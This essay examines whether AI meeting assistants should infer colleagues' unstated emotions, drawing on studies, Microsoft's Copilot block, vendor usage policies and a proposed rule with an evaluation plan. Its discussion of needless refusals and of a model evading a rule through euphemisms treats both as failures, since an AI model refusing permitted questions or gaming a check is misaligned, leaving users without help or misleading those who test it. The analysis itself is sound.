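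In a newer system, an AI agent asks each person privately for feedback after a meeting. Before the next one, it anonymously passes on only what that person has approved. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tested it in a laboratory with 28 people in seven groups, and found that speaking times became more balanced and meetings improved. At a small consulting firm, ten people used it mainly to reflect on their own behaviour. They were wary of disturbing the hierarchy, and they couldn't judge how credible anonymous feedback was. So asking people for feedback can be difficult at work, but it can help without the assistant guessing what anyone feels.

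None of these trials tested the practice in question, which is putting inferred feelings about named colleagues into notes for people who weren't there.

### Comparisons with people

A human note-taker might write "Priya was upset", and few people would think it seriously wrong. A defender of emotion inference could argue that software should be allowed to do the same, since it at least has no personal grudge against her.

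The comparison with human note-takers is less favourable than it looks. Formal minutes usually record decisions and tasks, and Priya would probably object if a secretary added "Priya was upset". Ben might write that in informal notes, but he can explain what he meant or apologize, and his mistakes affect only the meetings he writes up. An assistant that covers 500 six-person meetings a week has 3,000 chances to misdescribe someone's mood. If it did so in just 1% of cases, it would write 30 false statements a week, and nobody would be responsible for them in the way Ben is for his.

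Software has no grudges against colleagues, which is an advantage over a human note-taker, but a model can still treat some groups worse than others. Comparing the two therefore supports holding assistants to the standard of a careful human note-taker, who quotes people and keeps guesses about their moods out of the minutes.

Another argument is that models now read emotions better than people do. Park and colleagues note that face-reading software can match or beat untrained human judges on some restricted tests, but warn that this may not hold in natural settings. With text, models also identified more of the emotions writers reported than other readers did. But on many of these tests, a model outscores people by predicting what observers will say. That skill could help Priya learn how she comes across, but it gives Leah a forecast of other people's impressions, which may all be wrong.

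The people in these comparisons also usually don't know the person they are judging. To justify a sentence about emotion in the notes, the assistant's inference would have to be more accurate than what someone could learn by asking Priya.

### Help with reading other people

Some users have a stronger claim to this help. An autistic user may find it hard to tell whether "Fine" means agreement, and someone who has just moved from another country may not know that "that's an interesting idea" can be a polite no. Their colleagues pick this up without effort, so it seems unfair to withhold it from these users.

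Some autistic people already use AI to interpret what others mean. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes users who paste confusing messages into ChatGPT to find the subtext. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites research by Jang and colleagues, who found that autistic people preferred language models to human colleagues for help with communication at work, because the models were more available, neutral and private. *TwIPS* (2024) reports a laboratory test of a texting app that explains the tone of incoming messages. The eight autistic participants found the app a convenient way to get clarification. But the test used a simulation and a scripted conversation, so it couldn't show whether the explanations would match what a real sender felt.

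That gap matters because the users who most need an explanation may be least able to notice when it is wrong. If the assistant tells an autistic colleague that Priya is angry with him, he may apologize for something she never minded. The assistant can reduce this risk by explaining the remark instead of saying what Priya feels: "After two objections, 'I'm sure it'll be great' is often sarcastic, but it can also be a friendly way to end an argument. You could ask Priya whether she still has concerns." This mainly describes how people use English, and it leaves both readings open.

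*NeuroBridge* also objects that most such tools leave it to autistic people to adapt to everyone else. It instead helps non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating. A meeting assistant could do this by telling Mei that a short, literal answer isn't necessarily rude. Accessibility is a good reason to give a private explanation to the person who asks for it, but not to put Priya's supposed mood in everyone's notes. Sharing inferred moods could also hurt autistic colleagues whom the software misreads.

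### The right to a frank answer

Suppose Leah asks the assistant directly, "Was Priya annoyed?" If it refuses to discuss it, she may reasonably feel patronized. A friend who had been in the meeting would say "probably", and Leah could decide how much to trust that answer.

Leah is entitled to honesty about the evidence. The assistant could tell her, "Priya didn't say how she felt. She argued for Tuesday, Mei overruled her, and her last remark may have been sarcastic." This hides nothing in the transcript, and it is more useful than "probably" because Leah learns what to ask about.

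A defender can argue that if the model calculates that annoyance is the most likely reading, leaving that out is evasive. The assistant would be evasive if it denied that the remark could be sarcastic, or pretended that everyone was content. But it can be frank without volunteering every estimate it can produce about someone who isn't there to respond. A colleague who declines to speculate about Priya's marriage isn't being dishonest, even if he has a theory. Leah's question also differs from a question about her own work, because Priya would bear the consequences of a wrong guess.

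### Team averages

A score for the whole team names nobody, so it may seem to avoid the problem. In a small team, it often doesn't.

Suppose Priya, Mei, Ben and Omar, a designer, get sentiment scores from 0 to 100. Each person sees their own score and the team's average, as in Read AI's product. Mei has 80, Omar 75, Ben 70 and Priya 35, so the average is 65. If Mei, Omar and Ben compare scores, they can multiply the average by four to get 260, subtract their own total of 225, and find that Priya scored 35. Even if the average was rounded to 65, the true total is between 258 and 262, so they can tell that her score is between 33 and 37.

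Leah can make a similar estimate without knowing anyone's score. If Priya is on holiday the following week and the average rises to 75, Leah may conclude that Priya was lowering the average. The calculation gives 35 again if the other three scores haven't changed. If they rose because the agenda was easier, Leah will blame Priya for the effect of a difficult meeting.

Samrose and colleagues' dashboard compared "You" with "Rest of the Team". Their smallest team had three members, so for each member the rest of the team was two people. If one of those two had their camera off, any facial score for the rest of the team could come only from the other.

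Larger groups protect individuals better. In a group of 40, rounding the average to a whole number leaves the total uncertain by up to 20 points either way, so nobody could calculate one person's score precisely. The average also becomes less useful for noticing that somebody is unhappy, since a 40-point fall in one person's score lowers it by only one point.

Even an accurate average of a team's mood doesn't show what caused it. Green (October 2026) reported in *Employee listening* that software can detect from Slack messages and emails that a team's mood has worsened, but not whether the cause is too much work, a bad manager or a reorganization. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gave the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%. An employer can't tell whether one poor manager is responsible until it asks people whether they plan to stay, and why.

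Anna Tavis of New York University made the best case for the other side. She called surveys noisy, inaccurate snapshots and expects data from workplace software to replace much of what they do. Surveys also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In research by the survey company Perceptyx that Green cites, 71% of employees said their organization shared survey results, but only 51% said improvements followed. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner recommends using both methods, partly because asking is valuable in itself. On that view, a falling average in a large department is a reason to ask people what is wrong, even without a score for any individual.

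### Feedback on oneself

Many objections no longer apply when the assistant shows an inference only to the person it describes. If it tells Priya "you may look annoyed", she can compare that with what she feels and ignore it if it is wrong.

Park and colleagues tested this with 13 workers, who each used their software in five online meetings. It added coloured, comic-style effects to the user's own video image, visible only to that user, to suggest how others might read their expression. Ten said they paid closer attention to what their faces and head movements might convey. One discovered that they looked confused when thinking deeply, and found this helped them ask for an explanation. The software tended to flag another worker's thinking as a negative emotion, and that worker began to ignore it. A manager who received the same reading of a colleague might not have ignored it.

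The benefits were self-reported. Three participants believed that adjusting their expressions had improved how others responded to them, but the researchers couldn't check this with the other people in the meetings. Several also found the constant feedback tiring. One participant said they would have second thoughts about the display if other people could see it.

Feedback can also leave out emotions. In *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings*, Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues (2025) gave 18 workers software that showed each of them only their own smiles, nods, gaze and posture, and processed everything on their own computers. The researchers chose these cues partly because inferring states such as emotions is less accurate and objective, and partly because people may not know how to act on the result, since it is easier to sit up straight than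 to "be more engaged". In interviews, participants said they were more aware of their behaviour.

If workers want feedback on themselves, that is a good reason to offer it, provided that the feedback stays private and optional. If a manager can also see it, or can ask why someone has turned it off, workers lose the control that made it acceptable.

### If the assistant were never wrong

If an assistant could identify every feeling correctly, Priya would really have been frustrated whenever it described her that way in the notes. Premise 3 would then be true, and nobody would suffer from a false label.

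Priya could still object. She said "Fine" and left the call, perhaps because she had decided to accept Mei's decision without making a scene. People at work rely on being able to feel one thing and show another, so that they can stay polite to a difficult client or get over a disappointment before discussing it. An assistant that was never wrong would take this away more completely than one people could dismiss as unreliable. Its accuracy wouldn't entitle Priya's employer to know her feelings, just as the accuracy of a medical test doesn't entitle her employer to the result.

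A defender could answer that hidden resentment harms teams, and that Priya might be better off if Mei knew how she felt. Sometimes she would be, but Mei already knows that she overruled Priya and can ask her about it. Perfect accuracy would greatly strengthen the case for private help with reading other people, but it wouldn't settle who else should be told what the assistant inferred.

### Consent and the norms of a meeting

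Priya never agreed to let software describe her feelings. A defender might say that she accepted it by joining a call that displayed a note-taking icon. But the icon meant that software was taking notes, and she could reasonably expect those notes to cover the release date, not her feelings.

Asking Priya's permission wouldn't fully solve the problem. Samrose and colleagues recruited only teams in which everyone agreed to take part, and they still warned that members might feel coerced into joining a group effort. They also worried that employers might use the data in performance evaluations. If three people agree and Priya declines, the notes will describe everyone's mood but hers, and readers may wonder what she is hiding.

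According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which people disclosed it, so the objection doesn't depend on secrecy. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. In the release meeting, Priya shared her words and tone of voice with Mei and Ben so that the three could settle a date. An inferred mood in the notes is a different kind of information. It comes from software, reaches people who weren't there, and remains searchable long after the release.

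The obvious reply is that meetings aren't private, since Priya was speaking at work, to colleagues, on her employer's system. That is true, but norms still govern what people may do with what they see and hear. For example, everyone in an open-plan office can see who goes to the toilet and when, but most of them would object if someone kept a weekly list of these trips.

A better reply is that norms change. Recording every meeting would once have seemed strange, and mood notes might come to seem normal too. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Mood notes would then have to help teams decide or work together better, by enough to outweigh any harm to the people described, and the trials so far don't show that. Norms also differ between teams. If a team opens its meetings by asking everyone how they are,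 it may be perfectly appropriate to quote the answers in notes for that team, though perhaps not to send the same notes to the whole department.

### How far the arguments reach

The main argument supports having assistants report objections, unresolved questions and feelings that people state themselves. It doesn't support inferring unstated feelings, because the evidence that such inferences are accurate is too weak and readers have better ways to find out how colleagues feel. Leah's claim to a frank answer is a reason to tell her what the transcript contains and what it leaves unclear.

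Two arguments support inferring the emotions of the user or of a large group, but not those of a named colleague. Priya may want to know how she comes across, and a presenter may want to know how an audience of 200 reacted.

The argument that comes closest to justifying inference about a colleague's emotions is that some users need help reading other people. It supports giving a user who asks a private, tentative explanation of a particular remark. Concern for a colleague's welfare is not a strong reason to go further, because the colleague's words are usually a better guide than a label. If Priya had said "I can't keep doing this", Ben would learn more from that sentence than from being told she was distressed.

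## How an assistant's specification can set the limit

Priya's employer could obey EU law and still receive notes that call her frustrated. Any stricter limit has to come from the companies that build and deploy the assistant. They can write a usage policy, which covers what customers may do with the software, and a specification, which covers how the assistant should behave, including what it writes when nobody has asked about feelings.

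### Microsoft's block

In December 2024, Microsoft gave administrators a setting for Teams meetings that made Copilot, its AI assistant, decline questions about a person's performance, emotions or traits. Until then, Copilot would use people's words to answer questions such as whether someone was happy, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings*, a guide for administrators. Microsoft left the setting off by default, and it applied only to a group of users whom an administrator had chosen.

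Copilot applied the restriction to questions from people in that group, not to questions about them. If Priya was in the group and Leah wasn't, Copilot would refuse to discuss Leah's mood with Priya but would still discuss Priya's mood with Leah. To protect Priya, the employer had to restrict everyone who might ask about her.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft extended the block to all users and retired the setting. The change apparently follows from Microsoft's responsible AI principles, under which the company blocks generated evaluations of workers' performance and judgments about human emotion. Leah can therefore no longer ask Copilot about Priya's mood, even if her employer would allow it.

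A block on questions can be too broad. The 2024 version of the restriction also prevented people from asking "is Tony participating in this meeting", as Office 365 for IT Pros noted. Whether Tony spoke is a fact that anyone with the transcript can check.

The block can also miss some inferences about emotions, because it applies to prompts. Teams writes recaps without anyone asking about feelings, and a Microsoft notice to administrators lists Intelligent Recap as a separate AI feature from Copilot. Microsoft's descriptions of the block don't extend it to recaps. As described, the block would stop Copilot from answering "Was Priya frustrated?", but Teams could still write in a recap that she was. Microsoft may restrict the wording of recaps in some other way.

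Microsoft has also treated sales meetings differently. Its help page for Copilot for Sales describes a sentiment rating, based on the meeting transcript, that is meant to show sellers whether a conversation was mostly positive, neutral or negative. Microsoft warns that the rating can misinterpret sarcasm. It advises sellers to follow up with customers directly and not to treat the rating as a definitive assessment of any individual.

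### Rules for customers

The companies that supply language models to notetaker firms rely partly on their terms of use to limit emotion inference. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to infer "an individual's emotions in the workplace" or in education, unless there is a medical or safety need. This rule is worded like the ban in the EU's AI Act, but it applies to customers everywhere and isn't limited to biometric data. OpenAI's help page for customers, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, also omits the biometric limit when it describes the Act.

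Taken literally, OpenAI's policy is stricter than the European Commission's reading of the AI Act. A notetaker company that used OpenAI's models to score each teammate's mood from a transcript would probably comply with the Act's ban but break its agreement with OpenAI, and could lose access to the models.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from building or supporting "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, again with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such policies. The ban applies beyond workplaces, but it exempts analysis that people have agreed to or that is aggregated or anonymized. The note-taking icon on Priya's call would hardly count as agreement.

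It is less clear whether Anthropic's ban covers transcripts. "Emotional recognition systems" resembles the AI Act's term for systems that use biometric data, while "techniques" seems broader. The ban also seems aimed at products designed to detect emotions, so it might not cover a summarizer that occasionally writes "frustrated".

Both companies also restrict the use of their models in employment decisions. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review any AI recommendation about a worker's performance or behaviour, and that the worker be told AI was involved. These requirements don't cover internal summarization that isn't itself the final recommendation. When Leah asked how Priya had handled deadlines, the assistant answered that Priya "was often frustrated by deadlines". That answer might fall within the exclusion, in which case the policy wouldn't entitle Priya to learn about it.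 Human review wouldn't have caught the error either, since Leah read the answer and believed it.

A further weakness of a usage policy is that an employer who has promised not to infer emotions can't control every adjective the model writes. OpenAI (2025) explains in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that many violations are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the output later. Leah's review, written months after the meeting, is an example. But an inferred emotion is already in the output, so the model can avoid writing "Priya was frustrated" regardless of what Leah later does with the notes.

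### Rules for the model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Two rules in the October 2025 version are relevant to meeting notes. Under the first, the assistant should not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, and what counts as private depends partly on context. A colleague's unspoken mood could count as private, but the rule's examples involve phone numbers, home addresses and similar details.

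The second rule allows the assistant to summarize, translate or classify material the user has supplied, even if the assistant would normally withhold such content. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the assistant turns it into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The justification is that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk. The assistant may use only what is in the material and may not fill in missing parts of restricted content.

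This reasoning supports quoting Priya to someone who already has the transcript, but not telling them that she was frustrated, because that isn't in the transcript. The rule permits classifying the text, such as sorting remarks into objections and proposals, but that doesn't extend to classifying the speakers as calm or frustrated. The justification is also weaker for shared notes, because some readers never had the transcript.

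### Blocking a topic or governing the sentence

A developer can block questions about emotion, as Microsoft does, or set a standard for every sentence the assistant writes. Blocking is easier to explain, and easier to test because an employer can type "Was Ben happy?" and see whether the assistant declines. Blocking also leaves less to the model's judgement, which helps if the model is poor at telling a quotation from an inference.

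But the same question can have both a permitted and a forbidden answer. If someone asks how Mei felt, "Mei said she was relieved" is accurate and "Mei was anxious about sales" is a guess. A topic block would refuse both answers, while a rule about individual sentences would allow only the first. That rule would apply equally to an unprompted recap, a spreadsheet or an email that the assistant drafts for Leah. The drawback is that the model has to check each statement about a person against what that person said.

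Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and tries to explain the rules it does set. But a firm rule is better than judgement for deciding when a colleague's mood is clear enough to mention, because wrong labels often look convincing and the model rarely learns that they were wrong. The model still needs judgement to recognize a loaded verb or decide which remarks matter, and an explanation of the rule would help it handle unforeseen cases.

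### Who may change the rule

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec one of five levels of authority, which determine who can override it. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds an application on its models, such as a notetaker company. The table shows what would happen to a rule against inferring colleagues' emotions at each level.

| Level | Who could override the rule | Result |
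|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | The rule would bind every product, including a tool for emotion researchers |
| System | Only OpenAI | OpenAI could fix the rule for meetings and drop it elsewhere |
| Developer | The notetaker company | The company could switch the rule off, but Leah couldn't |
| User | The company or Leah, explicitly | Leah could tell the assistant to ignore the rule |
| Guideline | The company or Leah, even by implication | Leah's question about Priya's mood might be enough |

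OpenAI prefers the guideline level where possible, because it wants to give users control and avoid paternalism. That makes sense when the person changing a default also bears the consequences. Leah can change her mind if she asks for bullet points and finds them hard to read. But when she asks for guesses about Priya's emotions, a wrong one harms Priya, who took no part in the decision.

A root-level rule would be excessive because OpenAI reserves that level mostly for preventing catastrophes, physical harm and illegal acts, and some people have good reasons to study emotion in transcripts. The system level fits better because OpenAI can use it to vary rules between products. A notetaker company that licenses a model can't set system-level rules, but it can put the limit in its own instructions, which rank above anything Leah types.

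Employers may also have reasons to adjust the rule. A company should be free to make it stricter, for example by keeping even quoted feelings out of notes sent to a whole department. If it could also relax the rule, the protection would depend on the party with the most power over Priya's job.

### Colleagues who give no instructions

Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the three parties Claude helps: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the users. When Leah asks about the release meeting, Priya is not a principal. The Model Spec also gives quoted text and uploaded files no authority by default. If Priya had said during the call, "Please keep my mood out of the notes," the assistant would not have to treat that as an instruction.

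Words in a transcript should not command the assistant, because anyone in a meeting could then say "leave the budget decision out of the notes" and the assistant would omit it. But a person's interests can count even if she has no authority over the assistant. The Model Spec's privacy rule already protects people who aren't part of the conversation. Priya's request would also be useful evidence of what she considers private. Since she can't instruct the assistant, the specification has to protect her from the start.

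### Regions and input channels

Applying the rule everywhere is simpler than applying it only where the law requires something similar. If Priya is in Ireland, Mei is in New York and Leah reads the notes in London, a location-based rule has to specify whose location matters, and the assistant may not have everyone's location. A single rule also fits the evidence, since guesses about Priya's mood are no more accurate in New York than in Ireland.

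Some rules depend on the kind of data instead. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which governs customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, forbade attempts to infer emotional states from characteristics such as facial expressions or speech patterns. A company can mostly comply with such a rule by giving the model only a transcript. The model could still guess emotions from the words, so the assistant also needs a rule about the sentences it writes.

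### A draft rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal and not the policy of any company:

> Report what people said, did and decided, including objections and unresolved disagreements. Report a colleague's feelings only if they stated them and the reader needs to know, and attribute the statement. Never infer the unstated feelings or attitudes of a person or small team from words, voice, face or behaviour, even if you hedge the inference or only imply it with a loaded verb. If the user asks for such an inference, report the relevant remarks, say what is still unclear and suggest asking the person. In a private answer, you may explain the ways a remark could be read, without choosing one, and how the user's own words might come across. Operators may make this rule stricter but may not relax it.

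The specification begins with objections because an assistant that has learned only to avoid mentioning feelings may also leave out disagreement. It mentions hedges and loaded verbs because a model could otherwise appear to comply by replacing "Priya was frustrated" with "Priya seemed frustrated" or "Priya snapped."

The assistant may report a remark only if the reader needs to know it, because even an accurate quotation can do harm. If Ben says he will be away on Thursday because he has been low since his father died, the notes can mention his absence without the reason. The assistant has to judge what readers need, and it will sometimes leave out a remark that someone wanted on record. That person can add the remark to the notes, but they can't take back one that 40 colleagues have already read.

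The rule has no exception for medical or safety reasons, although both companies' usage policies include one. An assistant that summarizes meetings doesn't need one. If someone says "I can't cope any more", the assistant can pass on those words to a user who asks, which is more useful than offering a diagnosis. A product for clinicians would need a different rule.

The specification lets the assistant explain a remark to help users who find it hard to read other people. It limits these explanations to private answers because a list of possible interpretations would look strange in shared notes, and readers would probably remember only the worst one.

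### Five requests about the release meeting

In the release meeting, Priya objected to a Friday release, Mei overruled her, and Priya said "Fine. Ship it Friday. I'm sure it'll be great." Under the rule, the answer depends on who asks and what they ask for.

An assistant told to "summarize this" could give Leah, who missed the meeting, this summary: "Mei chose Friday for the release because she had promised it to sales. Priya proposed Tuesday because the payment tests are failing and nobody is on call this weekend. Ben said the last release went fine despite failing tests. Priya replied that she had fixed that release on the Saturday. The group didn't decide who will deal with payment problems this weekend. Ben will call Priya."

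Leah most needs the sentence about the weekend, because she can still do something about it. Mei did say she was relieved, but the answer leaves this out because no reader needs it. It also leaves out Ben's remark that Priya was upset, because that is his inference about her feelings.

If Mei asks, "Was Priya annoyed with me?", the assistant could write: "Priya didn't say. She objected to Friday twice, and after you decided, she said, 'I'm sure it'll be great.' That could be sarcastic, or a friendly way of ending the discussion. You could ask her, and settling who covers the weekend may also help."

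Mei might instead ask, "Why was Priya annoyed with me?" This question assumes Priya was annoyed, and an assistant that only listed reasons would confirm it. The assistant should first explain that Priya didn't say she was annoyed, then give her objections. The August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so a developer could treat Mei's question as one example of that broader problem.

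If Leah asks "Who was negative?", the assistant could write, "I can't judge people's attitudes, but I can list the problems they raised. The payment tests are failing, and nobody is on call this weekend. Priya raised both and suggested releasing on Tuesday instead." The assistant shouldn't answer "Priya", but it shouldn't simply refuse either, because Leah may only want to know what could go wrong.

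Leah may still conclude that Priya was negative. The assistant can't prevent that without hiding who made the objections, and Priya may well want credit for them if the payments fail. But Leah now has Priya's reasons, and she would have to ignore them to put the objections down to a bad attitude.

If Priya asks, "How did I come across?", she is requesting an inference about herself. The assistant could write: "You gave two reasons for waiting and proposed another date. After that, 'I'm sure it'll be great' could sound sarcastic, especially to someone reading it later. After you left, Ben said you were upset. If that's wrong, you may want to tell him."

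The assistant should include Ben's remark in this answer if Priya has access to the full transcript. The remark is the only direct evidence of how anyone saw her, and she can correct it. Sharing it may embarrass Ben, because he spoke after she had left, so a company might reasonably withhold anything said in a person's absence. The assistant also shouldn't guess what Mei thought of her, because that would be an inference about Mei.

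**"Did anyone say they were struggling?"** is a question about what people said, so the assistant can answer it directly: "No. Priya did say that nobody is on call this weekend and that she fixed the last release on a Saturday." An assistant blocked from answering questions about emotion might well refuse, even though the user may be trying to help. If Priya had said "I can't keep doing this," the assistant should quote her, even though she didn't use the word "struggling."

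The same question would be more troubling if a manager asked it about every meeting in the past year. Even if each quotation were accurate, together they would form a file on who had admitted to finding work hard. The draft rule wouldn't prevent this. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from aggregating or monitoring people's private or sensitive information without their authorization, and an employer could also limit such questions to one meeting at a time.

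### Testing the rule

A model may not follow a rule just because its developer has published it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests to measure how well they follow it. A developer could build a similar test for meeting notes.

It could start with 300 invented meetings, each in two versions. In one version, somebody states a feeling that matters to the work, such as "I'm worn out by these weekend fixes." The other omits only that line. Many of the meetings should include an objection, a sarcastic remark or a decision that someone accepts reluctantly. Giving the assistant the five requests for each version would produce 3,000 answers, which people could check for four kinds of error.

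| Error | What counts | Which answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported label | A colleague is given a feeling or attitude they didn't state | All |
| Omitted self-report | A relevant stated feeling is missing, or has the wrong name attached | Summaries and answers about struggling, for the versions with a stated feeling |
| Lost disagreement | An objection is missing, or the answer claims agreement that nobody expressed | Summaries of meetings with an objection |
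| Needless refusal | The assistant declines without giving the facts it could have given | All |

The developer should report the four results separately, because a single combined score could hide that an assistant is useless. An assistant that refused every request would produce no unsupported labels, and one that deleted every emotion word might produce almost none.

The checkers compare each answer with the transcript, so they don't need to know what the people in the meetings felt. This makes the test far easier than measuring whether an emotion detector is right. The checkers will still disagree about words such as "concerned", so at least two people should judge each answer independently, using definitions agreed beforehand. A language model could do some of the checking, but it may share the tested model's tendencies. Stricter instructions don't guarantee better checking. When Asgari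 and colleagues' model made its checklist for summaries stricter, many accurate summaries began to fail.

A small test can also miss rare errors. An assistant that mislabelled someone in 1% of its summaries would have about a 5% chance of producing 300 summaries with no such error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 summaries without an error. Summaries of the two versions of a meeting shouldn't count as independent, because the versions are so similar.

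If the model receives audio, the developer can have an actor record Priya's lines once in a cheerful voice and once in an angry one, at the same volume. The words are the same, so the summaries should describe her the same way. If "frustrated" or "blunt" appears more often with the angry recording, the model is basing its description of her partly on tone of voice.

### How the rule could fail

A model that learns to avoid emotion words may switch to euphemisms. "Priya was candid about the date", "Priya has strong views on testing" and "there was some energy around the release" would all pass a simple filter, but office workers would understand the emotions they imply. Banning these phrases too would only lead the model to use others.

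A better check is to measure what readers conclude. The developer could give one group the transcript and another only the summary, then ask both how Priya felt and how sure they are. If the summary readers are more convinced that she was angry, the summary has added to that impression, even if nobody can identify the word responsible. The summary could also have this effect by leaving out her reasons, which the first test would count as lost disagreement.

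Refusals can also reveal how someone seemed to feel. If the assistant answers "Ben seemed fine" when asked about Ben, but "I can't comment on people's emotions" when asked about Priya, Leah would soon learn that a refusal means the person seemed unhappy. The assistant has to give the same answer about both, that they didn't describe their feelings, even though nothing in the transcript suggests that Ben was unhappy.

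A company that enforces the rule with keywords will probably block too much. Engineers run stress tests, designers discuss pain points, and a sales team may spend an hour on why customers are angry about their invoices. The draft rule covers colleagues' feelings, so it shouldn't affect any of this. If Ben says that a client is furious, the notes should include his report, since the team may need to respond that day.

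Old notes can also cause errors. If the company adopts the rule in December, its archive will still contain "Priya was frustrated" from the spring. An assistant that searches the archive may repeat the sentence and treat it as well supported because it comes from a document. Under the rule, only Priya's own statement would justify repeating it, so the assistant should check the transcript or leave the label out. Deleting old labels would be safer, though few companies will want to review years of notes.

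Leah can also copy the transcript into another chatbot and ask for its opinion. The assistant's specification can't prevent this, although the employer can limit who downloads transcripts and which tools staff use. The rule still keeps a guess out of the notes that everyone else receives.

One reader objected to Microsoft's block in a comment on Office 365 for IT Pros, arguing that people will keep making biased judgements about each other, "and now there's no 2nd opinion from AI". This is a fair objection to a flat refusal. If Mei is convinced that Priya is angry with her, the most useful reply may be that "I'm sure it'll be great" could also be friendly. The draft rule allows the assistant to tell her that.
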